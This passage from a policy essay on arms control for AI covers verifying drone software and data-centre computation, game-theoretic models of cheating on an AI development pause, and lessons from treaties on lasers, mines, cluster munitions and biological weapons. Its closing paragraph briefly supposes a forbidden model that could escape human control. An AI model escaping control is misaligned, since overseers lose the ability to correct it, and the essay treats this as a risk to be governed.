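The brigade could show the inspector its code, but an enemy who has read the code may know how to fool the drone. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that they endanger the state being inspected. Drawing on this work in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) expect arms control for AI in general to fail for the same reason, although they favour mutual restraint on superintelligence.

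Digital fingerprints could reduce the problem. A fingerprint is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could study the code once in a secure room and later confirm that a drone carries the same version without seeing the code again. They could confirm this only for the drones they are shown, and only at the time of the check.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are secure devices that sit beside an AI chip and check what it computes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers building them into drones. An army could stop the checks at any time, for example on the first day of a war. Its rival would then know something had changed and could respond in kind, so the arrangement might last as long as both sides wanted it to. It is unclear whether engineers can turn a commitment such as "a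 person approves every target" into a rule a device can check.

The controls proposed for large AI models would probably miss drones too, because they apply to large clusters of chips, which drone software may not need. Much of the technology is also freely available. Ukrainian manufacturers build attack drones with Betaflight, an open-source program for flying small multi-rotor aircraft, according to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026). Inspectors who visited every declared arms factory would still miss a workshop that assembles drones from parts ordered online.

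Breaches are also hard to identify after an attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that public information often cannot establish how much a person was involved in a particular strike. The wreckage may show that a drone could choose its own target, but not whether it did so in that strike. The army that launched it may have a log, but may not want to share it.

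Governments have also refused monitoring that posed no technical difficulty. In 2015 Switzerland and the Red Cross proposed annual meetings at which states would review how well they were following the laws of war. Digital Journal's *Red Cross meet fails to agree on global plan* reports that a conference of more than 100 countries failed to approve the plan. Better technology for inspecting drones would not remove that reluctance.

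### What inspectors could see in a data centre

A large AI data centre is much harder to hide than a setting in a file. It can use as much electricity as a small city and is visible in satellite images, and most of its advanced chips come from one manufacturer. Inspectors could watch the fences and gates to ensure no chips enter or leave unrecorded. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as highly feasible within two years and cites a precedent in START, a nuclear arms treaty between Washington and Moscow. Inspectors could also install their own cameras inside. Not every method works at every site, since a mix of old and new chips can make a site harder to assess because they differ in energy efficiency.

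Counting a data centre's chips does not show what they are computing. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and fuel for a power station needs much less enrichment than a bomb. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that no physical trace in a data centre separates permitted from prohibited computation. An operator could use the same chips to answer customers' questions and later to train a prohibited model.

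Inspectors could check a company's records by repeating some of the recorded work. Suppose the records show 1,000 hours of ordinary customer service, but 100 of those hours were secret training. If inspectors repeat 20 hours chosen at random and compare the results with the records, they have about an 88% chance of selecting at least one false hour. They would need computers that both governments trust and a way to protect the customers' messages and the model. This check would not reveal undeclared sites.

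*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* concludes that chips could in principle report on their own use, but that the mechanisms may take several years to develop and install. Scher and colleagues would therefore begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. The inspectors' first task would be to distinguish training from the ordinary running of existing models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, from security features in the chips to whistleblower programmes, so that a cheat who gets past one may still be caught by another.

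Nobody has yet tested a full system of this kind between rival governments with one side trying to cheat. Sweijs and Romansky mention a useful model from nuclear arms control, in which Norway and Britain practised verifying the dismantlement of a mock-up warhead. In an equivalent exercise for AI, one team could hide a training run in a working data centre while another searched for it. The exercise would cost little compared with a failed treaty, and governments could run it before agreeing on any limit.

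Even good verification does not guarantee an agreement. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, though both countries had decades of practice at counting missiles.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is more pessimistic. It compares AI with earlier arms-control problems in eight respects and rates AI as the worst case in all of them. It also calls it "structurally impossible" to restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI, because the technologies are identical. This is a strong argument against banning the underlying software but a much weaker one against rules on use, since two governments can require a person to decide on a nuclear launch without separating military AI from civilian AI anywhere else.

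### When cheating pays

How much inspection an agreement needs depends on what each side could gain by cheating. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. Each can keep to the pause or secretly continue. Each cell lists country A's payoff first and country B's second.

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
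| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The inputs are invented. Gan gives survival a value of 1 and strategic control a value of 4. If both countries pause, they share control, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and each has costs of 0.2, so each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that advances alone gets all the control, with a 20% chance of catastrophe and costs of 0.8, so it gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. If both race, the chance of catastrophe rises to 40% and each gets 1.0.

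Without inspections, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by advancing whether B pauses (3.2 instead of 2.5) or advances (1.0 instead of 0.6). The same is true for B, so both advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

If inspectors catch B early enough for A to resume its own programme, B gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of this is 20%, B can expect 0.8 × 3.2 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 2.76 from cheating, which is still more than the 2.5 it gets from complying. If the chance is 50%, B can expect only 2.1. Cheating and complying are equally good for B at about 32%, so even inspectors who miss two violations out of three could make cheating the worse choice.

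A government that cheats anyway would succeed 68% of the time at that level of inspection. Reducing that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which in Gan's example would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the pause. The most monitoring that both countries would pay for would catch about half of the cheating attempts that began at the start of the pause.

Inspectors also have to detect cheating quickly. When Gan's pause begins, the country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen technology, but computing power keeps growing, so two years later that country would need fewer than six. As that time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it would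 rule the agreement out from the start.

A shared limit can be stable without inspectors if secret development is dangerous enough to the country that does it. In Gan's table, if a lone programme has more than a 34% chance of ending in catastrophe, a country whose rival pauses does better by pausing too than by cheating. Each country would then keep to the pause if it trusted the other to do the same, but would still race if it expected the other to race.

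Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar zone of trust. They assume that a country which wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. Take two evenly matched countries, a contest in which the winner takes everything, and little uncertainty about the technology. By their formulas, a race is the only stable outcome if losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Above about 8.9 times, each country pauses even if the other races. Between those figures a pause and a race are both stable. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the lower figure falls from 1.6 to about 0.8, so an offer to share the benefits of AI could do some of the work of an inspector. (Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.)

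Other researchers assume different payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give each country 5 for mutual restraint and 3 for racing alone, so neither gains by racing while the other holds back. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1 each. The pair does better by playing safe only if the risk that unsafe players accumulate can exceed about 13%.

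Which table applies therefore depends heavily on how dangerous a government thinks AI is. President Trump has called warnings of catastrophic AI risk a hoax, while a Chinese party journal has warned of human extinction. If both statements reflect what the two governments believe, inspectors could give China the assurance it needs, but the United States could still see no reason to pause.

Gan's model includes the financial cost of monitoring but not the secrets it exposes, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. It assumes that every finding is true and public, whereas real inspectors might have only an odd pattern of electricity use, and a government could restart its programme over a false alarm. It also treats a temporary lead as decisive, although in Gan's own simulation a leader that waits out a three-year pause while its rival cheats still reaches the most advanced stage of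 AI first. Roussel and colleagues add that the two countries in their own model have no elections, and that more competitors would probably make a pause harder to sustain.

### What earlier bans achieved

Because agreement requires consensus, any deal on autonomous weapons will probably reflect "the lowest common denominator", according to the Los Angeles Times. The CCW has not banned a whole class of weapon since blinding lasers in 1995, though it adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying the Guardian in *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, overlooks that protocol when it reports that the CCW has adopted no new weapons law in 30 years.

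The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is good evidence that consensus can produce meaningful norms. About 110 states have joined it, including the United States, Russia and China. Before it was adopted, the US Army was developing a laser that could blind soldiers, and a Chinese company was advertising one for export. The Pentagon cancelled the Army's project the month states adopted the protocol, and no army is known to have blinded enemy soldiers on a large scale with lasers since.

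The protocol covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies could keep their laser range-finders. A test based on design would work poorly for a drone with both a piloted and an autonomous mode, and the expert group on autonomous weapons did not adopt one.

**Landmines.** In 1996 CCW parties tightened their rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate one outside the convention, and 122 signed it in December 1997. China, India, Russia and the United States all stayed out of the ban, but they are bound by the 1996 rule that anti-personnel mines must contain enough metal for a detector to find them.

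More than 160 states joined the Mine Ban Treaty. They have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in mines has almost stopped. But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which suggests that even a well-established ban depends on how safe its members feel. The comparison with AI fails on stockpiles, because a government cannot destroy autonomy in front of witnesses the way it can destroy mines, since an update can restore autonomy overnight.

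**Cluster munitions.** Norway led a similar process after CCW parties again failed to agree, and more than 110 states have joined the resulting 2008 treaty. Its members have destroyed all the stocks they declared. Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in the war in Ukraine, and the United States supplied some of Ukraine's.

The treaty shows how precise a ban can be when only willing states write it. It exempts a weapon with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. The negotiators treated a bomblet's ability to find its own target as a safeguard because such weapons would scatter fewer explosives over fields and villages, but campaigners now want to restrict much the same ability.

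UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, argued in 2021 that the deadlock over autonomous weapons resembled the conditions that led to the mine and cluster-munition treaties. Five years later, states have still not opened treaty negotiations outside the CCW. They have enough backing to do so, since 76 states supported moving to negotiations by September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

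The General Assembly offers another way to get past a veto. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted it by vote within a week. China joined seven years later, Russia never joined, and the United States signed but did not ratify. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could stigmatise some weapons and restrict its members' weapons, but most of the leading producers might ignore it for years.

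**Biological weapons.** The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is widely accepted, with nearly 190 parties, and strict, banning development and possession as well as transfer. But it has no inspectors. After signing, the Soviet Union, one of the three governments that oversaw the treaty, secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

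The treaty still had some value because it made biological weapons illegitimate and forced the Soviet Union to hide and deny what it was doing. But 13 years passed between the leak and the admission, while Gan's inspectors would have 12 months at most. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, arguing that they would miss cheats and expose commercial and military secrets. A country that secretly trains a better AI model can also sell it to hospitals and banks, which makes AI harder to restrain than biological weapons. But a secret training run at the frontier needs far more electricity than a laboratory growing anthrax, so in that respect AI is easier to restrain.

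### Participation, strictness and precision

These treaties suggest that states can combine wide participation, strict rules and precise wording only when a rule is narrow. The blinding-laser protocol came close to combining all three because it banned so little. In the seven AI cases, negotiators tried to cover more and gave up some participation, strictness or precision.

The United States and Russia stayed on board after the paragraph on manufacture and transfer was removed from the expert text. In November, CCW parties preserved consensus by replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate". Far fewer states supported the practical declaration from A Coruña than the vaguer one from Seoul. China published the narrow promise on nuclear weapons but has not confirmed the broad one on military decisions.

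The proposals on catastrophic risk follow much the same pattern. More than 300 prominent people signed the call for red lines, which did not commit them to any particular line. In Seoul, companies each agreed to set their own thresholds, while the governments that wanted shared thresholds have apparently agreed on none. No government has signed up to the draft treaty on superintelligence, which is strict and gives exact figures.

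States sometimes stay away for reasons other than a rule's strictness. The A Coruña summit took place during a quarrel between the United States and its European allies, and Russia's objections in Geneva were partly about who could speak. Precision can also make a strict rule easier to accept, as the cluster-munition treaty's exemption did for armies that wanted to keep certain weapons. Similarly, the ICRC (2026) proposal to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, would forbid a great deal, but a general could tell fairly easily what remained legal.

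### Where war and catastrophe differ

Negotiators seeking a rule on autonomous weapons can start from the law of war, and much of the argument is about how to apply duties that every government accepts. There is hardly any shared law on catastrophic AI risk, and even California and the EU define that risk differently.

The rules would also bind different parties. A military norm has to cover states, armed groups and possibly anyone with a workshop, since Righetti and Boulanin think any motivated group could build a mobile weapon from commercial parts. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, so they are easier to monitor, but they are private. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas companies are driving AI. A treaty on AI development would therefore work only if each government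 could control companies that its economy and armed forces increasingly depend on.

People can see the harm done in war, even when they can't see AI's role in it. Antena 3 reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war. Survivors and journalists can describe such strikes, and the campaign against landmines relied heavily on people who had lost limbs. For catastrophic risk, campaigners' evidence is mostly experiments, forecasts and near misses such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Asking governments to act before there are victims is sensible, but it makes winning votes harder.

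The most important difference between the two sets of norms may be how much harm a single breach can do. If a drone unlawfully kills a shepherd, a court can punish the commander and the army can change its procedures. The norm did not protect the shepherd, but it can still protect others, just as the ban on attacking civilians has survived many violations. After a breach of a limit on dangerous AI, there may be no chance to correct the failure. Suppose ten organisations could each build a forbidden model, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one of them does so within ten years is about 63%. A 99% compliance rate would be good for most armies, but it might be far too low for a model that could escape human control.
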